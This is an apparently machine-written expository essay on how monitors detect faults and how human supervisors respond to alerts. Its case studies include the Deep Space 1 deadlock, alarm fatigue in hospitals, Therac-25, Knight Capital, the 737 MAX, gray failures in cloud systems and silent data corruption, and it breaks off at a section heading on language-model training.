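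*Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* recounts that the operations team first sent commands to learn more about the state of the software, before doing anything that might change it. This was possible because the executive could still handle simple commands. The team then stopped the experiment, and by late afternoon it had found the cause.

Two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code, which works roughly like this:

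1. The thread checks a counter to see whether a new event has arrived.
2. If none has, it goes to sleep until the next event.
3. When it wakes, it signals the other thread and starts again.

If an event arrives after the check but before the thread falls asleep, the thread misses it, and the other thread then waits for a signal that never comes. Preventing any interruption between the check and the sleep fixes this. JPL reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug, since it appeared only when the timing was exactly wrong.

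Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake in another part of the executive by model checking a simplified version of the program. That part was itself a monitor, which compared the conditions that running tasks relied on with a database of conditions on board. Because of the mistake, it could stay asleep when a new inconsistency appeared. The code that failed in flight did not exist when they did this analysis.

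After the failure, the same research group tried to find the bug without help from the team that had already found it. They knew only that the bug involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, then passed these to colleagues without revealing what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the colleagues had built a model of the code, and a model checker found the deadlock in that model. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search.

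The managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send a corrected version, because there had been too little time to test it and the bug was unlikely to recur. The final six hours therefore ran with the bug still in place. During that run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and the Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state. Nayak and colleagues say that the mismatch turned out to be harmless and that handling such a situation was outside the experiment's scope.

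Supporters of Livingstone hoped it would prevent losses like that of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's sensors probably registered the unfolding of its legs as contact with the ground, so the engine shut down too early. In *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, Sandra Hayden, who managed a later Livingstone experiment, argues that the altimeter would still have shown some altitude and that software like Livingstone could have diagnosed the conflict. That is plausible, but to work out whether the altimeter or the leg sensors were wrong, the software would also have needed a third piece of evidence, such as the altitude predicted from the lander's earlier position and speed.

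### Robots and symptoms that appear late

A contradiction may appear long after the fault that caused it. *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that drops a piece while trying to insert it into a machine. The robot's sensors are too limited to detect the drop, so it reports success and records that the piece is in the machine. The error in the record becomes apparent only when the next processing step fails.

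The system has three layers, each with its own monitor and diagnosis program. The lowest carries out single skills such as gripping or driving, the middle one breaks a task into a sequence of skills, and the highest plans the tasks. Each layer passes its results and diagnoses upward. The higher layers work with less detail but cover a longer period, so they can detect errors that would not show up in any single skill.

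When an observation contradicts the robot's record of the world, the highest layer looks for a different history that would fit. It replaces an action with a faulty version of the same action, such as "inserted the piece" with "dropped the piece", or adds an outside event, such as someone removing the piece. If the new history agrees with the observation, the robot corrects its record accordingly. (Finding the step that went wrong is also a problem for AI agents built on language models.)

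Unlike the circuit method, this approach requires someone to describe in advance every way an action can fail and every outside event that matters. The search also takes a lot of computation. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues used the system in a robot competition based on factory logistics, where it always left the robots some way to recover. However, they call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that its layers are not yet well integrated. When the system can't determine the true state, the robots take aggressive recovery measures that may discard useful progress unnecessarily.

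### Dependency graphs on shuttle buses

A simpler method uses only the dependencies between parts. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) applies it to automated shuttle buses that carry passengers in ordinary traffic. German law requires a safety driver on board, and the drivers are not experts on the software, so the diagnosis has to be easy to understand.

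Small programs check individual parts of the bus, for instance by measuring how often a sensor sends data or how late a message arrives. The system sorts the results into eight groups, including sensors, localization, perception and planning, and links the groups in a dependency graph. Localization depends on the sensors, for example, and perception depends on localization. When a group has an error, the system marks every group that depends on it as "ignored". The driver's display then highlights the source of the problem and shows the dependent groups in grey.

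Orf and colleagues demonstrated this in six scenarios. When they injected a sensor failure without the dependency graph, errors appeared throughout the system. With the graph, only the sensor group remained in error. But the display first pointed briefly to localization, the wrong group, because the sensor check counts messages over a period of time and took longer to react. The system also considers what the bus is doing, so a missing plan counts as an error while the bus is driving but not while it waits at a stop.

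Marking a group as ignored can also hide a second fault. If perception fails independently while the sensors are in error, the driver won't learn about it until someone repairs the sensors. The method also works well only if most parts have their own check. In the circuit, where only F and G were measured at first, it would trace the problem to A1, which produces F, and overlook M1. Tests with six injected faults show that the method works as designed, but not how often it finds the right cause in everyday use.

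### Learning from earlier faults

Reiter contrasts diagnosis from first principles with diagnosis from experience, which relies on rules such as "with these symptoms, this part is usually to blame". Experts once wrote such rules by hand, as in the medical program MYCIN, but a learned method derives them from records of past faults. It needs no model of the system and can recognise patterns that nobody has explained, much as the researchers recognised the Remote Agent's bug from an earlier one.

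However, a learned method needs examples, and serious faults are rare. It has no basis for diagnosing a fault unlike any in its records, and a change to the equipment can make those records misleading. Statistical tools for finding bugs also tend to rank single locations in the code, so they don't show when only two faults together would explain a failure. A dependency graph has to be updated when the system changes, but it doesn't require records of past failures. Someone usually has to draw the graph, and Orf and colleagues suggest detecting the dependencies automatically as future work.

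The approaches can also be combined, because de Kleer and Williams's program already uses failure rates, which can come from service records. Suppose four identical components are connected in a row, and the input is correct but the output is wrong. If all four fail equally often, the best place to measure is in the middle. If records show that the first fails two and a half times as often as each of the others, the best place is right after it.

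## What the alert says and whether the supervisor acts on it

Failure rates also determine how far a supervisor should trust an alert. Suppose a monitor checks a system once an hour, and the system has a fault in one hour in 1,000. The monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, it catches 99 of the 100 faults but also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 hours, so only about 9% of its alarms indicate a real fault.

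Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *h* the probability that the monitor catches it, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

share of alarms that are true = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The precision of the alarms, also called the positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that signal a real fault. In the example it is below 50%, so a supervisor who assumes that any given alarm is probably false is correct, even though the monitor is very accurate. The negative predictive value is the share of silent hours in which nothing is wrong. In the example it is 99.999%, because the monitor misses one fault in 98,902 silent hours.

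Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more faults. The table is based on the assumptions that the monitor compares one noisy measurement with a threshold, and that the measurement is normally distributed with the same spread in hours with a fault as in hours without one.

| False alarm rate in sound hours | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 hours | Share of alarms that are true |
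|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

Moving from 1% to 0.1% removes 899 false alarms and misses about 5 more faults. That is worthwhile if a missed fault does less than about 180 times as much harm as a false alarm. The next step removes only 90 false alarms and misses nearly 12 more faults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault does less than 8 times as much harm as a false alarm.

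Adding a second check of the same quality can work better than raising the threshold. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the system fails both checks, and the checks' errors are independent, it catches 98 of the 100 faults with about 10 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms are true. A shared cause of error would reduce this benefit, as it does for redundant sensors and programs.

In practice, a false alarm can also change what the supervisor does at the next alarm and when there is no alarm. The discussion above omits this effect by treating the harm from a false alarm as fixed.

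### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alert when it sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. A perfectly rational supervisor would base compliance only on the alert's positive predictive value (the probability that there is a problem when it sounds) and reliance only on its negative predictive value (the probability that there is no problem when it is silent). False alarms would therefore not affect reliance, and misses would not affect compliance.

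*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment on whether people behave this way. While using a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, 32 students also monitored a gauge and pressed a key when its value left the permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it failed in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The others heard a spoken alert from an automated aid and knew in advance what kind of mistakes it made.

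| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Mean response time to a failure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 true | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 true, with 32 failures missed | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true, 32 false | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

Sensitivity measures how well people told failures from normal readings. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, but the one that gave false alarms hurt performance much more. Students who used it performed worse on the gauge than students with no aid. Even when its alert was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. The other aid's misses did not slow students' responses to its alerts.

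The false alarms also affected how much students relied on the aid when it was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until it alerted them. But in the quiet seconds at the start of each trial, they tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. Their evidence is strong for the gauge, but the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant on the joystick task.

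False alarms may have had this wider effect because people notice them at once, whereas a miss can go unnoticed. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed that difference in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by telling participants after every answer whether they had been right. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The green cue was right 90% of the time throughout. Students relied on it when 95% of red cues were correct, but stopped relying on it when only 75% were. So the effect does not depend on false alarms being easier to notice.

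The students also did worse than they would have done by following the cues. People can therefore trust a fairly good alert too little, and a supervisor's second look does not necessarily improve a decision.

### The "cry wolf" effect at work

Field evidence that false alarms make people slow or careless is mixed. Much of it comes from hospitals because their monitors sound so many alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier studies in which more than 80% of alarms required no action.

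For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 13% of the alarms about patients' conditions required action in intensive care, and only 1% did on an ordinary ward. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room.

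| Alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

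The slowest responses became much slower as alarms accumulated, although the median response time on the ward barely changed. Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, so alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation. A nurse who has checked the same loose sensor five times may also be right to finish another task first.

In a later study by the same group, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, so tiredness may explain some delays that look like distrust.

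More frequent alarms slowed staff very little in three Swedish emergency departments. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms and found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe one. Each additional 128 alarms an hour added one second. However, confirming an alarm on a monitor takes less effort than assessing a patient.

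Air traffic control provides the best evidence against a general cry wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Across the five control centres, 47% of the alerts were false, but centres with more false alerts did not have slower responses, more ignored true alerts or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert, so a missing response may mean that the controller already knew about the conflict. This complicates the finding in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* that controllers did not respond to most alerts.

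The difference between the nurses and the controllers may come from how much information they have besides the alarm. A controller can watch the aircraft on a screen, but a nurse outside the room has little other information, and the same is often true of people supervising automated systems.

The evidence on false tornado warnings is similarly mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect* (2019) reports that 75% of US tornado warnings are false. In that study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they took protective action. But casualty records from 1986 to 2004 show more deaths and injuries where more of the warnings had been false. People's survey answers may not match what they do during a storm.

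### Alarm floods

A supervisor can fail to act even on alarms she trusts if too many arrive together. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The outlet valve of one vessel stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing in. Hours later, hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives this account in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). The report recommends, among other things, that displays summarize the mass balance, the same rule that exposes the leaking tank.

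Alarm floods became common partly because alarms became easier to add. On an old control panel, each alarm needed its own wiring, light and space, so adding one could mean removing another. On a computer, an engineer only has to enter a value, and many engineers set alarms on everything.

The two best-known sets of rules are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no response belongs in a log. By this definition, a contradiction in a system's state should trigger an alarm only if the operator can act on it in time.

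The standard also gives targets for each operator:

- **Average rate.** About 6 alarms an hour is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage.
- **Floods.** A flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time.
- **Priority.** About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, according to how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator must act.

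EEMUA 191 warns that operators will probably abandon an alarm system that produces more than 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after an upset. At Milford Haven, each of the two operators would have faced a higher rate than that even if they had shared the alarms equally.

These limits restrict how many monitors one person can supervise. The hourly monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 0.011 alarms an hour, so 550 of them would reach the limit of 6 an hour, mostly with false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the same person could supervise about 3,100. The targets are rules of thumb for process plants, though, and an operator could handle far fewer alarms if each took an hour to investigate instead of a minute.

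### Grouping and suppression

A dependency graph or a diagnosis program can group the alarms that come from one fault. For example, if pressure gauges A and B lose their common power supply, the supervisor can receive one alert about the supply instead of separate alarms from every check that uses the gauges. The supervisor should still be able to see the individual alarms, in case one of them comes from a second fault.

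ISA-18.2 allows operators to hide, or "shelve", an alarm for a limited time and allows designers to suppress alarms that are meaningless in a particular state. For example, a low-flow alarm can be suppressed when a pump is off, because low flow is then normal. But this relies on the system's own record of its state. If a controller wrongly records the pump as off, it will hide the low-flow alarm just when that alarm could expose the mistake. The system should therefore also check the pump's recorded state against another measurement, such as the current its motor draws.

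Robot operators often see an alarm only when it recurs faster than a set rate. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, point out that this can hide a true alarm that occurs only once. They suggest showing every alert at first and letting a simple model learn which ones the operator dismisses. But an operator who dismisses true alarms out of habit would teach the model to hide them.

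When designers do not deal with nuisance alarms, users may find their own ways to suppress them. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses responded to false alarms by ignoring the monitors, setting the thresholds to extreme values or switching the alarms off. Even a brief suppression can use up the time available to respond, as Uber's one-second delay in braking did in Tempe.

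### Therac-25 and "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986.

The operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed "e" for electrons, and corrected the entry within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the software had already begun to set up the beam and missed the change. This left the machine in an inconsistent state, with its moving parts positioned for electrons and its beam at the far higher strength used for X-rays. When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" with a low-priority message, "treatment pause". It also displayed a delivered dose of 6 units of radiation out of 202. She pressed "P"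 to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The patient should have received 180 rads. Later estimates put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment. The operating manual did not explain Malfunction 54. Another document listed it only as a "dose input 2" error, which according to the manufacturer meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. The reading of 6 units next to the message suggested the harmless case, a low dose, but it was wrong because the intense beam had overwhelmed the detectors.

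The operator's decision makes sense given her testimony that the machine often stopped and that most of its messages had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's training had also led her to believe that an overdose was practically impossible. On 11 April, after tests had failed to reproduce the problem, the same message appeared during the treatment of another patient, who died three weeks later. After that treatment, the operator and the hospital's physicist worked out how to reproduce the message by entering the correction quickly.

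### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital was a large American stock-trading firm. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of its eight trading servers but left the old version on the eighth. The new software used a setting that switched on a disused function called Power Peg in the old version.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 in the morning, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending unintended orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and eventually lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock markets, explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and that staff generally did not read such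 messages when they arrived.

Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss, far longer than a driver or pilot usually has. But the emails went to a group instead of a person with a duty to respond, and their wording did not indicate the consequences. Someone who read "Power Peg disabled" might have found it reassuring. A useful alert would have stated that one of eight servers was running a different version, and that trading should not start until all eight matched.

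Poor information also made the repair worse. While staff were looking for the cause after the market had opened, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth.

### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the original version, an automatic function called MCAS used one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if the angle seemed too high. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have appeared when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

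Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have this alert, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which left about 80% of the fleet without it. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and decided to fix it in a software update planned for 2020. It did not tell the aviation regulator until after the first fatal crash. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported this in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

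In October 2018, a Lion Air aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with a badly calibrated replacement sensor, whose readings differed from the other sensor's by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, but the crew regained control and landed. They reported the airspeed, altitude and control-force warnings they had seen, and engineers worked on those symptoms overnight. The aircraft crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board.

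The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the flight, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), lists the missing alert as a contributing factor. Without the alert, the first crew could not report that the sensors disagreed, and the engineers could not use that information to find the faulty sensor.

It is less clear how much the alert would have helped the pilots in flight. It could not have shown which sensor was wrong, and its message did not mention MCAS, which the pilots' manuals did not describe. It would have been most useful on the ground, where engineers had time to test both sensors. An alert that is too vague to act on immediately can therefore still be worth keeping for the next person who deals with the system.

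### What an alert should contain

These cases suggest five things to include in an alert, besides the fact that a check has failed. For the leaking tank, suppose the downstream vessel had room for 1,500 litres when the leak of 50 litres a minute began, and the alert appears three minutes later.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Outlet valve reads closed, but the level has fallen 30 mm in 3 minutes |
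| Likely source | Leaking valve or stuck position sensor; possibly a faulty level gauge |
| Confidence | About half of earlier alerts of this kind were true |
| Time left | About 27 minutes until the vessel downstream overflows |
| Available actions | Close the manual valve below the tank, then compare the level with the sight glass |

The detailed values and their history can sit one step behind the message, where engineers will need them later.

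An alert's confidence figure is easy to get wrong. A monitor that catches 99% of faults may be right in far fewer than 99% of its alarms, and in the first example it was right in only 9%. The alert should specify whether its figure is the probability that something is wrong or the probability that a particular part is to blame. If there are too few past alerts to support a percentage, it is better to list the possible causes in order of likelihood.

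The software should base the time left on the most harmful cause that is still plausible. The first action it suggests should, if possible, be safe under every likely diagnosis. Closing the manual valve stops the leak if there is one, and does little harm if the level gauge is wrong. By contrast, the Therac-25 let the operator proceed with a single keystroke when the only safe action was to stop and examine the patient.

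### Time to take over

An estimate of the time left is useful only if the designer knows how long people take to respond. Most measurements of this come from driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a mean of about 2.7 seconds to respond to a request to take over. They took longer when holding a phone or tablet and responded faster in urgent situations.

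Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers take over at their own pace on a simulated motorway. The median was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of these drivers could presumably have reacted faster in an emergency, but a system that allows everyone 5 seconds would still give many of them too little time.

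In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers who took back the wheel needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their steering. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers given 5 seconds' warning decided faster but drove worse than those given 7. A fast response to an alert is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor has understood the problem.

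Designers sometimes assume a response time without measuring it under realistic conditions. Boeing assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation of MCAS within 4 seconds. According to the House committee, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. It is safer to plan for people who don't respond in time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after a request to take over before the car begins stopping on its own.

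In settings other than vehicles, responding to an alert includes finding out what is happening and often travelling to the equipment. The nurses in intensive care left one alarm in ten unanswered for more than 18 minutes, even when there had been few recent alarms. A plant that needs a response within 10 minutes therefore can't rely on a median response time of 2 minutes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

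European law will require some systems to support this kind of supervision. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

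- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

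None of this applies yet. Most high-risk uses were originally due to be covered from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

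Article 14 covers much of what went wrong in the three cases. The Therac-25's operator could not interpret its output, and Knight's staff were not in a position to detect the anomaly. But the article does not limit false alarms, set a minimum time for a response, or specify what an alert must contain. It also addresses only the risk of trusting a system too much, whereas the students who heard false alarms trusted theirs too little. To show that oversight is effective, a provider would have to measure how often the alerts are true and how long real supervisors take to act on them.

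## Faults that leave the system running

Some faults never raise an alert, so measuring how supervisors respond to alerts reveals nothing about them. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) starts from an incident of this kind. On a group of servers running ZooKeeper, a program that keeps shared settings for groups of computers, writes had been timing out for more than ten minutes, although reads still worked. The lead server still passed its health check, in which it receives the message "ruok" and replies "imok".

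A network problem had blocked the server while it was copying its data to another machine. The thread doing the copying held a lock, which stops other threads from changing data while one thread uses it, so every thread that needed to write had to wait. The health check did not need the lock, so it did not have to wait. A heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is running, shows only that the part of the program that sends it still works. The tank's controller could send a heartbeat every second while the routine that reads the level gauge is stuck.

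### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines this pattern based on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In its model, applications use a system, such as a storage service. Inside the system, an observer gathers evidence about the system's health, and a reactor makes repairs when the observer finds a problem. A gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy.

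| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Application finds the system healthy** | No visible failure, though a fault may be latent | Early warning or false alarm |
| **Application finds a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, such as a crash |

One fault can move through several of these cells. A program that gradually uses up memory seems healthy at first, then slows down for its users, and finally crashes. The observer notices the fault only when the program crashes.

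In one Azure incident, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. The monitoring software still received their heartbeats through a program on their host computer, which bypassed the broken connection, so it recorded the machines as healthy until customers complained.

In another incident, a storage manager chose which servers should receive new data. One server was very short of capacity, but a bug in resource reporting hid the shortage, so the manager kept sending it data. The server crashed, restarted with the same shortage, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service. This reduced total capacity, and other servers began to fail in the same way.

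Redundancy can make gray failures worse. A server often splits one request among many others and waits for nearly all of them to reply. If a network has *n* central switches and the request goes to *m* servers, the probability that it passes through a particular switch is

1 − ((*n* − 1) / *n*)*ᵐ*.

When a request contacts 50 servers through a network with 16 switches, the probability that it crosses a given switch at least once is 96%, so one switch that silently drops packets can delay almost every request. If the switch had crashed, the network would have routed traffic around it. With 32 switches the probability is still 80%, and the network is about twice as likely to contain a faulty switch.

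Huang and colleagues suggest monitoring several signs of health instead of a heartbeat alone, sending test traffic that resembles what applications send, and combining reports from many machines. But test traffic adds load to a system that may already be performing poorly.

### One hundred partial failures

Lou and colleagues studied 100 partial failures, in which a process keeps running but some of its functions stop, slow down severely or go wrong. They sampled bug reports marked as critical, taking 20 from each of five widely used systems.

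| Consequence | Failures out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A function gets stuck | 48 | A standby server waits indefinitely for a frozen main server and cannot take over |
| A function becomes very slow | 17 | After an upgrade, reading from a database takes over 100 milliseconds instead of 6 |
| The result is silently wrong | 15 | A web server returns an image when a browser asks for a script |
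| A module runs on in an undefined state | 13 | A listener leaves its main loop, and new servers can no longer join the group |

The three most common causes, which accounted for 48 of the failures, were unexpected errors, calls that never returned, and bad error handling, including handlers that swallow exceptions. In 71 cases, the failure needed a particular environment, a particular input or a fault in another process, so it would have been hard to expose by testing before release. The median diagnosis took 6 days and 5 hours, often because confusing symptoms misled developers.

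The true share of silent failures is probably higher than 15%, because a wrong result appears in a bug tracker only after someone notices it. Testing also misses some bugs that cause partial failures. Wu, Pan and Huang (2024), in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, found 20 new ones in the latest releases of six extensively tested systems.

### Watchdogs that imitate the program

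Lou and colleagues built a tool called OmegaGen, which analyses a program's code and generates a watchdog for it. The watchdog is a monitor that runs inside the same process and repeatedly tries out the program's own risky operations. OmegaGen and the watchdog work as follows:

1. OmegaGen looks for loops that may run as long as the server does, and marks every routine they call. It ignores one-off tasks, such as creating a database.
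2. Within those routines, it selects operations whose success depends on their surroundings, such as writing a file, using the network or waiting for a lock. It leaves out arithmetic and sorting, which developers can test before release.
3. It removes everything else but keeps the order in which routines call one another. All that remains of the routine that blocked in ZooKeeper is the call that writes a record.
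4. It adds hooks to the main program that give the watchdog current data to work with. If the main program has not reached a hook, the watchdog skips that check.
5. It keeps the watchdog from interfering. The watchdog uses copies of data that might change, and writes to a test file in the same folder as the real file, so a failing disk affects both. When the program reads something, the two share the result.
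6. The watchdog runs each operation with a time limit, 4 seconds by default, and records any exception. It also tracks how long operations usually take, which can expose a gradual slowdown.
7. If an operation fails, the watchdog repeats it or runs a confirming test that a developer has written. Its report gives the matching place in the main program and the data it used.

To test the watchdogs, Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures in six large systems. The watchdogs detected 20, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. The systems' own heartbeats detected none, and the best of four other detectors caught 11. In 11 of the 20 detected cases the watchdog identified the exact faulty instruction, and in 7 more it identified the right function or one that led to it. In one of these cases, a user had originally spent more than two days finding the cause.

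The comparison somewhat favours the watchdogs. Seven of the 22 failures came from the study that had shaped OmegaGen's rules, and 8 of the 20 detections relied on rules written for the specific system being tested. The default rules alone detected 12, one more than the best alternative. That alternative, a script that scanned logs and health measurements, also caught both failures that the watchdogs missed. In one of them, a missing entry in a list of network addresses made a program retry for ever. OmegaGen had not classified the faulty operation as risky because it mostly built a data structure.

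The watchdogs raised no false alarms in normal use, but under heavy load or during brief disturbances, up to about 1% of checks produced one. Each check runs once a second, so at that rate a single check could raise 36 false alarms an hour. Confirming tests lowered the worst rate to 0.07%, or about 2.5 an hour, but developers have to write most of those tests themselves. The watchdogs also reduced the amount of work the systems could do by 5.0% to 6.6%.

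### Processors that compute wrong answers

A correct program can still produce wrong results if its processor miscalculates. When nothing signals the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated while decompressing files, which caused rows to disappear from a database. *Cores that don't count*, by Google engineers from the same year, describes similar faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers for the finding that such errors come from defects in individual devices and may appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

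Google has since published measurements from its data centres. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times what the industry expects. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 kinds of computer, and was highest in the second most recent generation, so newer chips are not clearly better.

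Among processors known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. For AI accelerators, chips designed to train and run AI models, it was one every 45 days. These errors are frequent compared with those caused by radiation, as Mitra and colleagues note, but still rare enough to be hard to catch. If they came at random, an hour of testing would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the median faulty processor.

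Silent data corruption seldom produces values that are obviously wrong. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a graphics processor (GPU), the most common type of chip for training AI models. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result, so a check for these values would miss about 99% of the corruptions.

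### Corruption while a language model trains

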